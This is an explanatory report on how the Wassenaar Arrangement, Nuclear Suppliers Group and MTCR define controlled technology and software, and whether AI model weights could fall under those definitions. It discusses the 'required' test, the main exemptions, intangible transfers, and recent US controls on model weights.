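# Export controls on technology and software in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, as precedents for AI model weights

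## What are the three regimes, and what are model weights?

Export controls are national laws that require a company or person to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. Governments with advanced industries draw up many of their lists of controlled items together, in informal groups called regimes. Three of these regimes cover knowledge and code as well as hardware: the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and "dual-use" goods that have both civilian and military uses.

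A trained AI model is, for practical purposes, a file of numbers called weights, and someone with access to the file can copy it across a border in minutes. Can rules that governments wrote with machine tools, centrifuges and rockets in mind govern such a file? Only the United States has tried. It introduced a control on the most advanced models in January 2025, never enforced it, and removed it in November 2026. Whether the older rules offer a better precedent depends on how they work and on what exactly the file is.

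### Three informal groups

Wassenaar has the widest scope of the three regimes. It replaced COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. COCOM's 17 members agreed in November 1993 that its East-West focus no longer served a purpose, and they disbanded it the following March. Governments agreed on a successor in December 1995 in Wassenaar, a suburb of The Hague, and the new body began work in 1996 with 33 states. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page now names 42. Its stated aim is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods by making transfers more transparent and governments more careful about them. It keeps a Munitions List for items designed for military use and a much longer list of dual-use goods and technologies.

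The NSG is older and covers a narrower subject. India's test of a nuclear device in 1974 showed that a state could misuse technology it had received for peaceful purposes, and the main suppliers began meeting to agree on conditions of sale. The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates its establishment to 1975, although its membership list puts the first seven governments, including the United States and Russia, under 1974. It published its first guidelines in 1978. They include the Trigger List, which covers items made especially for nuclear use; exporting one triggers a requirement for International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards in the receiving country. The group added a dual-use list in 1992, after it emerged that Iraq had bought uncontrolled industrial goods and used them to build controlled ones. Before adding an item to that second list, the group asks whether proliferators have sought it,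 whether governments can control it, and whether doing so would be feasible and useful. The question of control is the difficult one for model weights, because a file can be copied in minutes.

The G7 countries formed the MTCR in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons, and in 1992 the partners widened its scope to missiles for chemical and biological weapons. The MTCR has 35 partners today. SIPRI (2022), a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that membership had largely stopped growing since the early 2000s. The MTCR's control list has two tiers. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, their major subsystems, and related software and technology. Partners rarely license these exports. Category II covers less sensitive components, as well as missiles with the same range but a smaller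 payload, which partners license in the ordinary way.

Only the United States and Russia, of the four states that matter most for the comparison with AI, belong to all three groups.

| | Wassenaar Arrangement | Nuclear Suppliers Group | MTCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1995–96 | 1975 | 1987 |
| Members | 42 | 48 | 35 |
| United States | Yes (founder) | Yes (1974) | Yes (1987) |
| Russia | Yes (founder) | Yes (1974) | Yes (1995) |
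| China | No | Yes (2004) | No |
| India | Yes (joined later) | No | Yes (2016) |

China applied to join the MTCR in 2004 and pledged to follow its guidelines voluntarily. The partners rejected the application over concerns about what Chinese entities were still supplying, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. India's repeated bids to join the NSG have failed because India is not a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains.

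A state outside a regime has made no membership commitment to apply the regime's list to its own exports. Any member can block a change to the list, because all three groups decide by consensus. Russia belongs to all three and can therefore veto changes in each. The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) mentions reports that Russia has used its veto at Wassenaar against controls on emerging technologies.

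### From a common list to a licence

None of the three regimes is based on a treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group describes itself as a voluntary and non-binding association, and the MTCR as an informal political understanding. A regime's control list becomes legally binding only when a member writes it into its own law.

In the European Union, for example, a 2021 regulation requires an authorisation to export the dual-use items listed in its annex. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which is directly binding in every member state, replaced the whole annex, partly to include changes that the regimes had made during 2024. It entered into force in mid-November 2025, at least ten months after the regimes made those changes. The next annual update took effect on 20 November 2026. Other governments keep their own timetables, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's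 *Control Lists* page advises exporters to ask national authorities when a change applies.

A licence is a government's permission to export. Typically the exporter tells the national licensing authority what it wants to send, to whom and for what use, and the authority approves the export, refuses it or attaches conditions. Putting an item on a control list therefore does not ban its export, as the MTCR states about its own controls. The outcome depends heavily on whether the authority weighs each application on its merits or applies a presumption of denial, under which it refuses unless the applicant shows why it should approve the export.

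The regimes take no part in these decisions. Wassenaar states decide alone and report certain transfers and refusals to the others every six months. The NSG and the MTCR are stricter, because a government that wants to approve an export another member has refused must consult that member first. But the MTCR has no regime-wide arrangements for checking that partners comply.

Both the NSG and the MTCR also expect their members to have "catch-all" controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item if it may be intended for a nuclear explosive or for a missile that would deliver weapons of mass destruction. A catch-all might already cover a file of weights, but only where a government had grounds to suspect that kind of end use. Most of the worry about advanced AI models extends beyond those uses.

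### How a Wassenaar entry works

The dual-use list has nine categories, including special materials (1), electronics (3), computers (4), and aerospace and propulsion (9). Each category has the same five parts: systems, equipment and components (A); test, inspection and production equipment (B); materials (C); software (D); and technology (E), which roughly means the know-how for developing, producing or using something.

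Composites are a good example because they appear in all five. A composite is a material such as carbon fibre set in a surrounding substance, the matrix. Composites are strong and light, which makes them useful in aircraft and missiles. The details below come from the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022). The member states have amended the lists since then, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions ceramic composites among the most recently changed entries.

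Entry 1.A.2 covers composite structures and laminates. One version of the entry covers carbon fibre in a metal or carbon matrix if the fibre's "specific modulus" exceeds 10.15 million metres and its "specific tensile strength" exceeds 177,000 metres. These are stiffness and strength divided by weight per unit of volume, which is why the unit is the metre. Entry 1.B.1 covers the machines that make and inspect composites, such as filament winders that coordinate their motion in three or more axes. Entry 1.C.10 covers the fibres themselves and, in its paragraph e, fibres already soaked in resin. For instance, it covers carbon fibre in a phenolic resin if the fibre exceeds the same two thresholds and the resin has a glass transition temperature, the point at which it begins to soften, of at least 180 °C.

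The last two parts cover intangible items. Entry 1.D.1 controls software specially designed or modified for the development, production or use of the machines in 1.B. Entry 1.E.1 controls technology for the development or production of the composites, the machines and the materials. An engineer who emails production data for a controlled laminate to a colleague abroad may need a licence even if no laminate ever leaves the factory.

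Most of this software and technology is listed because of a physical object elsewhere on the list, but the format also allows entries that stand alone. Entry 1.D.2 controls software for developing several broad types of composite without referring to the thresholds in 1.A.2, and part of 1.E.2 controls the technology for making two named families of polymer without referring to any other entry. The United States, whose own list follows the same layout, numbered its short-lived entry for model weights 4E091, which places it under computers (4) and technology (E).

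Numbers like those for carbon fibre are control parameters, the measurable properties that decide whether an item is on the list. The regimes prefer properties that both an exporter and an official can check. For example, Wassenaar controls certain lathes if they return to the same position to within 0.9 micrometres along an axis shorter than a metre. A technical note explains how a manufacturer can establish that figure for a whole model of machine by testing five of them to an international standard and averaging the results. A control on model weights would also need a parameter, but no test procedure for AI models is as settled as the one for lathes.

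### What is in the file

Most current AI models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a very long series of simple calculations. The architecture is the plan of those calculations: how many layers there are, how large each one is and how they connect. The weights are the numbers that the calculations use. In the simplest kind of layer, the model computes

y = f(Wx + b)

where x is the list of numbers coming in, W and b are weights, f is a fixed function and y is the list of numbers that goes on to the next layer. A large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, repeats operations of this sort across billions of weights to predict the next fragment of text.

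Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Training sets them. The weights begin as random numbers, the model makes predictions on a large body of data, and a program measures the error. It then works out how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here L is the error, ∂L/∂w is its rate of change with respect to the weight, and η is the size of the step. Training an advanced model means repeating this update on large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months. Using the finished model to answer a question is called inference, and a single answer costs a tiny fraction of what training did. Most of the money spent on building a model therefore goes into producing its weights. The weights do nothing on their own, but someone who also has the architecture and a fairly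 ordinary program for running it has a working model.

A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 140 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer in just under two minutes. A model with a trillion weights would take about 27 minutes. Unlike the seller of a machine tool, the sender keeps the original, and the recipient can make more perfect copies at almost no cost.

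A recipient can also change the model. The usual name for the result is a derivative, and there are several ways to make one:

- Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of data, to give the model a new skill or to alter its behaviour.
- Quantization stores each weight less precisely, for instance in 4 bits where the original used 16, which cuts the file to about a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality.
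- Pruning removes weights that contribute little to the output.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more related models, in the simplest case by averaging them.
- Distillation trains a second model, often a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of the first.

In the first four cases, the new file derives directly from the old one, but a distilled model can have a different architecture and share no weights with the model it was trained to imitate.

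### Holding a copy and querying a hosted model

Developers make models available in two main ways. They may publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight, or keep the weights on servers they control, which makes it closed-weight. Users of a closed-weight model send text over the internet and receive an answer, but they don't receive a copy of the weights.

The difference between these two kinds of access matters a great deal for export control. The developer of a hosted model can check who its customers are, log their requests, block some of them and close accounts. It can also correct or withdraw the model for everyone at once. A person with a copy of the weights needs no account and leaves no log with the developer. They can run the model on their own hardware for as long as they like, fine-tune away its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and pass the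 file on, and the developer has no practical way to take it back.

A company in California that serves customers in Asia from a data centre in Singapore has sent its weights abroad, even if no customer ever obtains them. If it serves the same customers from California, only questions and answers cross the border, but a competitor can still collect enough of the answers to distil a model of its own.

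## How do the regimes define technology and software?

All three regimes divide the intangible items on their lists into technology and software. A file that is neither technology nor software falls outside the lists. Each regime defines the two terms in a few lines. Much of the wording is the same, but some of the differences can decide whether an exporter needs a licence.

These general rules have been fairly stable. When the EU adopted the regimes' 2024 lists, it did not amend its own General Notes, according to *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). Wassenaar has since published another edition of its lists, which the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025) dates to 5 December 2025.

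### Technology, technical data and technical assistance

The Wassenaar Arrangement's December 2022 lists define technology as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product". The drawings for building a lathe are therefore technology in this sense, but the lathe itself is not. Development covers every stage before serial production, from design research to prototypes and pilot production. Production runs from product engineering through manufacture and assembly to testing and quality assurance. Use consists of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing.

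The information can be technical data or technical assistance. Technical data is recorded, and Wassenaar's examples include blueprints, diagrams, models, formulae, tables and manuals. Technical assistance passes from one person to another through instruction, training, consulting or working knowledge. For example, an engineer who explains over the telephone how to cure a carbon-fibre laminate is giving technical assistance, but if she emails a table of temperatures and pressures, she is sending technical data.

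The Missile Technology Control Regime's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) has almost the same definitions as Wassenaar, but its examples of technical data also include algorithms. That difference probably matters less than it seems, because the Wassenaar states have agreed that lists introduced by "such as" only give examples. Neither regime defines "models". Under Wassenaar's rules, an undefined word takes its ordinary dictionary meaning, which leaves open whether "models" could cover a trained AI model.

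American law defines technology more broadly. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs dual-use export controls, omits the word "specific" from its definition. The definition also covers information gained by looking, so a foreign visitor may receive technology by walking past a production line.

### The General Technology Note

On its own, Wassenaar's definition of technology would cover nearly every technical manual. The General Technology Note, a short text at the front of the dual-use list, narrows it considerably.

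The note limits control to technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item, and says that control follows "the provisions in each Category". Technology is therefore controlled only if an entry in part E of the relevant category covers it, and that entry may not cover all three activities. Entry 1.E.1 on composites, for example, covers development and production but not use, so it does not cover instructions for running a listed filament winder.

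The same information sometimes serves more than one activity. For gas turbine engines, the Wassenaar states agreed that development or production technology stays under control when a mechanic uses it for repair, rebuilding or overhaul. They exempted the documents that a mechanic needs for calibration or for replacing a worn unit.

The note's next sentence keeps required technology under control "even when applicable to any uncontrolled item". For example, although Wassenaar exempts semi-finished composite parts designed purely for sporting goods, an exporter needs a licence to send abroad a process required for making listed laminates, even to a customer who only wants to make tennis rackets. This is because the customer could also use the process to make the listed laminates.

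The note also exempts the minimum technology needed to install, operate, maintain or repair an item, if the item is unlisted or a government has authorised its export. The lawful buyer of a listed machine can therefore receive the operating manual without a second licence, but not the drawings for building another machine. The exemption does not apply to four entries, including one on the repair of composite structures, which would otherwise control little.

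The last part of the note exempts technology in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information necessary for a patent application.

Wassenaar's Munitions List has similar rules. It also covers the technology required to design, assemble and run a complete production plant for listed arms, even if none of the plant's components is on the list.

### What "required" leaves out

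"Required" has a much narrower meaning in the note than in everyday English, referring only to the portion of technology that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions".

The Bureau of Industry and Security illustrates the test with an imaginary product X, which is on the US list only if it operates at 400 MHz or above. A manufacturer with production technologies A, B and C can make versions of X that reach 399 MHz at most. A manufacturer that also has D and E can reach 400 MHz or more, so only D and E are required technology.

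| What the exporter sends | What the recipient can make with it | Required technology in the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | X at up to 399 MHz | None |
| A, B, C, D and E | X at 400 MHz or more | D and E |
| D and E only | Depends on what the recipient already has | D and E |

The first two rows restate the Bureau's example, and the third follows from the definition. Together they show that the test is whether a step takes the product across the threshold, not whether the step is indispensable. In the example, a manufacturer needs A, B and C to make a 400 MHz version of X, yet an exporter can send all three abroad without a licence under this rule.

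If a manufacturer also uses D to make an unlisted product that runs at 300 MHz, D remains controlled. The definition allows different products to share required technology, and the note controls such technology whatever the recipient uses it for. If governments raise the threshold for X to 500 MHz and the five technologies together reach only 450 MHz, D and E are no longer required for a listed product, although nothing about them has changed. The reach of a technology control therefore depends on the threshold in the equipment entry, and a badly chosen threshold also misdirects the control on technology.

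Some entries set no numerical performance threshold. The Bureau's example is a US entry for military aircraft, where the controlled characteristic is that the aircraft is specially designed for military use. Any technology peculiar to making an aircraft "for military use" then meets the test, "regardless of significance". An entry without a threshold can therefore cover far more know-how than one with a threshold, including trivial details.

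The 400 MHz example is also simpler than most manufacturing processes, because it assumes that each technology makes a separate contribution that the exporter can measure. In a real process, a tighter tolerance in step A may be part of the reason step D works at all, and engineers could reasonably disagree about which of the two is peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance. Neither Wassenaar nor the Bureau provides a formula for dividing responsibility between them, so the exporter has to make a technical judgement and be ready to defend it to the licensing authority.

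### "Directly associated" technology in the nuclear and missile rules

The other two regimes use a different phrase to link technology to listed items. The Missile Technology Control Regime controls technology "directly associated with any goods controlled in the Annex", following the provisions for each item and "to the extent permitted by national legislation". Its definition of technology uses "required" only where Wassenaar's has "necessary", and the Annex gives "required" no special meaning.

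The missile regime's wording appears to cover more technology. It would be hard to argue that production technologies A, B and C have no direct association with product X, so a government that applied this wording to the 400 MHz example could control all five technologies. The MTCR's Guidelines, a separate document that sets out licensing policy, also commit partners to scrutinising directly associated design and production technology as closely as the equipment itself.

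The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules come in two parts, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes as INFCIRC/254. *INFCIRC/254/Rev.13/Part 1* contains the guidelines for the Trigger List, and Part 2 covers dual-use equipment, materials, software and related technology. Here too, the controls cover technology "directly associated" with listed items. In a note that the IAEA circulated about an earlier revision of Part 1, the Russian government declared that the group's principles for safeguards and export controls should apply to technology directly associated with any item in the annexes. Both parts now tie technology to the development, production or use of listed items and divide it into technical data and technical assistance, as the other regimes do.

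The suppliers did not always use the same definition in both parts. A letter in the British Foreign Office's files, summarised in NonPro Archive's *Pages 80-81 from FCO 177-1350* (2023), supported replacing the definition in Part 1 with the more stringent one from Part 2. The letter dates from the early 1990s, since the writer described the group's policy on full-scope safeguards as new. The writer argued that specific information about Trigger List equipment could be more important to proliferators than the equipment itself. That argument will appeal to anyone who wants to control AI model weights, although the writer was thinking of nuclear plant.

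The table sets out the main differences between the three regimes' technology rules.

| | Wassenaar dual-use list | Nuclear Suppliers Group | MTCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a listed item | "Required", with a narrow definition | "Directly associated" | "Directly associated" |
| Know-how that an approved export brings with it | Minimum to install, operate, maintain or repair | Minimum to install, operate, maintain or repair | Minimum to install, operate, maintain or repair |
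| Control continues if the recipient makes something unlisted | Stated in the General Technology Note | Stated in some national lists | Not stated in the General Technology Note |
| Exemptions | Public domain, basic research, patent applications | Public domain, basic research | Public domain, basic research |

National law can merge the regimes' rules, so an exporter may never notice some of these differences. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) puts the three regimes' dual-use items in one annex, together with controls from two chemical and biological weapons bodies. In lists with this layout, one General Technology Note, with the "required" test, applies to categories 1 to 9. A separate nuclear note, with the "directly associated" link, applies only to category 0, which covers nuclear materials and equipment. Missile technology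 in the numbered categories is therefore subject to Wassenaar's narrower test, even though the missile regime never adopted it.

By contrast, Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, keeps the Wassenaar, nuclear and missile items in separate groups on its list. Exporters of identical files may therefore face differently organised rules, even if their governments belong to the same regimes.

### Software

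Wassenaar, the MTCR and the United States all define software as one or more programs or microprograms "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". A program is "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process", in a form that a computer can execute or that can be converted into one. A microprogram is a sequence of elementary instructions kept in a special store inside the machine. Because both definitions require instructions, a file that contains none is difficult to describe as software by itself.

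In practice, the phrase about a tangible medium doesn't exclude software sent over the internet. A program on a server's disk is already fixed in a tangible medium before anyone transmits it, and the Wassenaar states have separately agreed that their controls should extend to electronic transfers.

The rules treat source code and object code differently. Programmers write source code, and another program usually turns it into object code, which a machine can run. Source code can also teach a reader how something works, which brings it close to technology. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree that they may control source code either as software alone or as both software and technology, depending on national practice. One file can therefore fall under both terms.

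Wassenaar does not apply the "required" test to software, although the US definition extends it that far. Software entries usually depend on phrases such as "specially designed or modified" instead. The Missile Technology Control Regime explains what it means by several of these:

- "Specially designed" software has unique properties, as a result of its development, that distinguish it for a predetermined purpose. In the Annex's example, equipment specially designed for a missile has no other function or use.
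- "Modified" software is software that someone has intentionally changed to make it fit for a specified purpose, even if it remains suitable for other purposes.
- Software that is "usable in" or "capable of" something only has to be suitable for it. Nobody needs to have designed or configured it with that purpose in mind.

The wording of a control entry can matter more than the definition of software. A commercial program that simulates airflow over cars, aircraft and missiles is not "specially designed" for missiles under the Annex's strict reading of that phrase. If a company adapts the program to model the heating of a warhead during re-entry, the new version may count as "modified". An entry for software "usable in" missile design could cover even the original.

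A few Wassenaar entries control software for its own capabilities rather than for its connection to a machine. The Munitions List covers software for determining the effects of conventional, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Another entry covers software specially designed or modified to let unlisted equipment perform the military functions of listed equipment.

Wassenaar's General Software Note then exempts three kinds of software. The first is mass-market software, which qualifies if retailers sell it from stock without restriction, including by mail, telephone or electronic order, and users can install it without substantial further help from the supplier. The second is software in the public domain. The third is the minimum object code needed to install, operate, maintain or repair an item whose export a government has authorised. The mass-market and minimum-code exemptions do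 not apply to Wassenaar's controls on information security, which have their own rules for encryption.

The MTCR's software exemption is narrower. It also covers mass-market and public-domain software, but a further note limits the whole exemption to "general purpose, mass market" software. Read literally, this means that a specialised missile-guidance program remains controlled even if someone has put it online. The MTCR's exemption for public-domain technology has no such limit. Whether an item is classed as software or technology can therefore affect whether it remains controlled after publication, at least under the MTCR's text.

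The MTCR is more explicit than Wassenaar about updates. Approval to export a listed item also covers the minimum software needed to operate it safely, but not the source code. It covers later bug fixes too, provided they do not otherwise improve the item's capability or performance. Someone drafting a similar rule for AI models would have to decide how to treat a corrected model that is also more capable, since developers often release such models.

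### Public domain and basic scientific research

The regimes treat technology or software as "in the public domain" if someone has made it available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The MTCR adds that copyright restrictions alone do not take an item out of the public domain, so a textbook can qualify while its author still owns the copyright. A design manual that a company shares with twenty suppliers under a confidentiality agreement does not qualify, because the suppliers are not free to pass it on.

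American law uses "published" for a similar idea. Under either term, how the holder releases a file can matter as much as its contents, so open-weight models raise separate problems.

Wassenaar and the MTCR both define basic scientific research by its purpose, as experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn about the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The exemption does not depend on who employs the researchers. A company physicist studying why a fibre fractures may qualify, while a university team improving the fibre to meet an aircraft maker's specification probably does not. Much AI research is hard to classify under this definition, because the same experiment may reveal a general principle and produce a better product.

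In both regimes, this exemption applies to technology but does not appear in the software notes. A scientist who writes a listed program during a basic research project therefore cannot use the exemption to send the program abroad. The scientist would need a licence or another exemption, such as the one for software in the public domain.

Wassenaar's patent exemption is narrower still, covering only the minimum information necessary for an application. An inventor who wants to send more detail to a foreign patent office still needs to check the technology controls. The MTCR's technology note has no patent exemption.

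### How sending a file came to count as an export

Export controls developed around goods that a customs officer could stop at a border, and many governments at first had limited legal powers over anything else. In one of its statements on the General Technology Note, Wassenaar accordingly expects members to control intangible technology only "as far as the scope of their legislation will allow".

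In 2001 the members went further and agreed that national law should permit controls on listed software and technology "irrespective of the way in which the transfer takes place". At a minimum, governments should be able to control physical shipments and transmissions by electronic media, fax or telephone. The statement concerns exports from one country to another, so it does not cover a file that a company sends between two offices in the same country.

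At about the same time, in June 2000, the EU changed its dual-use system. SIPRI described the changes as important and observed that the control of intangible transfers had become a recognised problem in recent years. According to the Council of the European Union's *Export controls on transfers of software and technology by intangible means* (2005), Germany brought members of all the regimes together in Berlin in June 2004 to discuss such transfers. Germany then proposed guidelines for the MTCR, and the United States proposed a set for Wassenaar. The Council also noted that reviews of how member states applied the EU regulation had found continuing difficulties with the provision on electronic transfers.

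The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practices for Implementing Intangible Transfer of Technology Controls*, adopted at its 2006 plenary, calls control over intangible transfers of technology "critical to the credibility and effectiveness" of members' export control systems. It argues that clear and precise requirements make controls easier to apply, but acknowledges that regulating these transfers is inherently complex.

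The EU's current rule, Regulation 2021/821, treats sending listed software or technology outside the EU by email, fax, telephone or any other electronic means as an export. Describing the technology to someone over a voice connection can also count. The regulation also covers making software or technology available in electronic form to people outside the EU. A company in Munich that puts a listed design on its own server in Germany and gives a partner in Brazil the password may therefore have exported the design, even though it sent nothing. It is less clear whether the rule applies if the partner can only run a program on that server and never obtains a copy, which is how most customers use a closed-weight AI model.

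## Are model weights technology, software or neither?

An exporter who wants to send a file of weights abroad has to decide whether it is technology or software, because the tests and exemptions differ. For instance, only software can be exempt from control because it is on general sale.

In the United States the choice also affects who may work on a model, because releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 Harvard Law Review blog essay, this rule leaves out object code, which people can't easily read. Weights are at least as hard to read, so an AI company in California could probably let a foreign engineer handle listed weights without a licence if they counted as software, but would need one if they counted as technology.

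### Weights as software

The regimes define a program as a sequence of instructions. In the simple layer y = f(Wx + b), the instructions are to multiply, add and apply f, while W and b are numbers they operate on. A weights file holds billions of such numbers, usually with a short description of how they are arranged, but no instructions, so on a literal reading it is not software.

The EU's dual-use list distinguishes programs from parameters in a definition for sensors and lasers. Under the European Commission's text, equipment is user-programmable if users can insert, modify or replace its programs, but "entry of parameters" does not count. By that reasoning, loading new weights into an unchanged program is not reprogramming. The drafters were thinking about sensors, though, so the definition is weak evidence about AI.

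The literal reading also leaves out how little the program can do without trained weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that introduced the American control on weights, describes the outputs of an untrained model as "largely meaningless". It adds that architectures and supporting code are often public, or easier to reverse engineer than new weights are to train. Two models can run identical code and behave completely differently because their weights differ. Weights would easily qualify as software if the term meant whatever determines a computer's behaviour, but the regimes base their definition on instructions.

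Whether weights count as software may depend on how they are packaged. Ordinary programs contain data, such as constants and lookup tables, and it would be odd to classify that data separately. A developer who bundles the weights with the code that runs them is therefore probably exporting software. If the developer sends the code first and the weights later, the second file contains no program, although the recipient ends up with the same thing. A licensing authority that knew about both transfers would probably treat them as one export, but the definition does not require it to.

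The Bureau never fully resolved this question. It described AI models as "software programs" but, in the same rule, classified their weights as technology, under entry 4E091. These are compatible if the model is the whole program and the weights are one component, but the Bureau didn't explain in the background to the rule why a component of a program should count as technology. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the rule didn't specify whether models themselves are technology.

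### Weights as technology

The definition of technical data seems more likely to cover model weights, because its examples include models and tables, and a weights file is a set of very large tables that make up a model.

Mayer Brown points out that the word "models" has been in the American definition since at least 1996, which it says was well before AI models existed. That is true of today's commercial systems, although neural networks are decades older. The word appears among blueprints, plans, diagrams and formulae, so its drafters probably meant the kind of model an engineer uses to learn about a product. But the age of the wording doesn't settle whether the definition covers model weights, since governments routinely apply old definitions to new things.

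A better objection is that technology means *information*, and a person who reads a weights file learns nothing from it. But entry 3E225 in the EU list, which comes from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, already controls "technology" in the form of codes or keys that unlock frequency changers. These are power supplies that can set the speed of an electric motor, and enrichment plants use them to spin centrifuges. The related equipment entry covers models that deliver at least 40 volt-amperes at 600 hertz or more and hold the frequency to better than 0.2%. Some manufacturers sell machines that could reach this performance but ship them with a lock that keeps them below it. The equipment entry exempts a locked machine if unlocking it takes a listed key, and 3E225 covers the key. Software that unlocks these machines has a separate entry.

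A key is a string of characters that gives a machine the performance for which it is controlled. It contains no instructions, and its holder learns nothing about electronics from it. Weights do much the same for the code that runs a model, so the key is probably the closest analogy to weights in the lists.

The EU also has a technology entry for a new type of transistor that expressly includes "process recipes", the conditions and parameters for each manufacturing step. These too are mostly numbers for a machine to apply. But the entry is a weaker precedent because it appears to be one of the controls that EU governments accepted in 2025 in addition to those on the regimes' lists, as amended in 2024.

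So weights could count as technology even though they are just numbers. But the key unlocks a listed frequency changer, and the recipe is used to make a listed transistor. There is no obvious listed item that a general-purpose model unlocks or helps make.

### Which listed item needs the weights?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), offers a way around this problem by treating the weights themselves as technology. Rozenshtein was writing three days after the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its models. He asked whether export control law could cover the weights, the dangerous content a model produces, or any use of the running model, and judged the weights the "cleanest fit" because they are "the actual technology item itself". The Harvard Law Review essay cites him and concludes, a little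 more cautiously, that access to weights is "probably a technology release", since weights and architecture together make up the entire working model.

This view has considerable merit. Exporting a drawing is dangerous because the recipient may build something from it, but that takes materials, skill and time, whereas someone who receives model weights has almost nothing left to build.

But that is also why weights fit the regimes' definition of technology badly, since it always ties technology to some other product. If the weights are the finished product, the technology would be the knowledge needed to produce them, such as training methods and data selection. Wassenaar's control list likewise puts finished machines and programs in separate sections from know-how.

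Rozenshtein's reading is easier to support under American law than under the regimes' rules. Mayer Brown notes that the US statute defines technology as information necessary for a commodity, software or *other technology*. Weights are necessary for using the software that runs a model, and US regulations apply to many items that are not on the control list. Weights may therefore be technology in the United States even if no listed product is involved, although a licence requirement still needs another basis, such as a list entry or an order to a particular company. Wassenaar's General Technology Note controls technology only in connection with a listed item.

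The missing item causes difficulty even in the United States. Mayer Brown objects that the order against Anthropic named no item for which the company's models were necessary or required. The firm also distinguishes a model from its weights, and regards a control on the model itself as unprecedented. Rozenshtein's argument is about weights, so it does not justify everything the order covered. He accepts that a control on the weights alone would not affect ordinary customers of a hosted model, because the weights never leave the company's servers. It would affect the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be best placed to fix the problem that worried the government.

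A general model's weights might be required for some item already on the lists, but they are not required for the computers that run the model. The EU now lists computers containing very fast AI chips. Those computers reach their rated speed whatever model they run, so the weights contribute nothing to the performance that the entry controls.

"Intrusion software" is a more plausible candidate. It is software specially designed or modified to evade or defeat a computer's defences, in order to extract or alter data or make the machine follow outside instructions. In the EU text, one paragraph of entry 4E001 covers technology for developing it. Unlike the entry's other paragraphs, this one does not refer to the General Technology Note, with its narrow "required" test. According to public reporting summarised by Mayer Brown, Anthropic's models could find unknown vulnerabilities and write working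 code to exploit them. A government could argue that the weights of such a model are technology for developing intrusion software.

The argument is weaker than it first appears because technology has to be *specific* information, and the same weights that help someone write an exploit also help others translate contracts and debug payroll systems. The entry also exempts vulnerability disclosure and the response to cyber incidents, which are among the main legitimate uses of a model that is good at finding flaws. A model fine-tuned purely to write exploits would be a much better match, especially for the neighbouring entry on software specially designed or modified to generate intrusion software.

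The "required" test is also hard to apply to a general model. It works only if an exporter can hold back the controlled portion of the technology and send the rest, as in the Bureau's 400 MHz example. Nobody can reliably do that with a general model, because training spreads what the model learns about a subject across many weights that are also used for other subjects. The licensing authority must either let the whole file go or treat all of it as required, in which case a single controlled skill puts the entire model under licence, whatever the recipient wants it for.

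Under the EU list's rule for physical goods, an unlisted machine that contains a listed component needs a licence if the component is the machine's "principal element" and someone could feasibly remove it or use it for other purposes. Officials weigh the component's quantity, its value and the know-how involved to decide whether it is the principal element. The technology notes contain no such rule. If they did, most general models would probably not need a licence, since controlled knowledge makes up a tiny share of their value. But the comparison is imperfect, because a user can get at the knowledge in a model by asking questions, without removing anything.

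### Three models under the three regimes

The existing rules give very different results for different kinds of model. The table shows the likely position for three examples, assuming the weights are unpublished and no catch-all control applies.

| | Wassenaar | Nuclear Suppliers Group | MTCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language model | Probably not controlled; intrusion software is the best argument | Probably not controlled | Probably not controlled |
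| Model fine-tuned on controlled centrifuge data | Only if the data also covers a Wassenaar item | Probably controlled, as technology | Only if the data also covers an MTCR item |
| Network that replaces a missile flight simulation | Possibly, through the Munitions List | Not controlled | Probably controlled, as software or technology |

Even under the looser test of the nuclear and missile regimes, it would be a stretch to call a general language model trained on a large part of the internet "directly associated" with a centrifuge or a rocket motor. Most of what the model has learned about either comes from published material, which the regimes exempt.

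Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that frontier models can likely generate technical information that US arms and dual-use rules control. It also considers those rules ill-suited to regulating model output, because governments designed them for separate transfers of fixed information between known parties. A model's answers could be controlled technology even if no control-list entry covered its weights.

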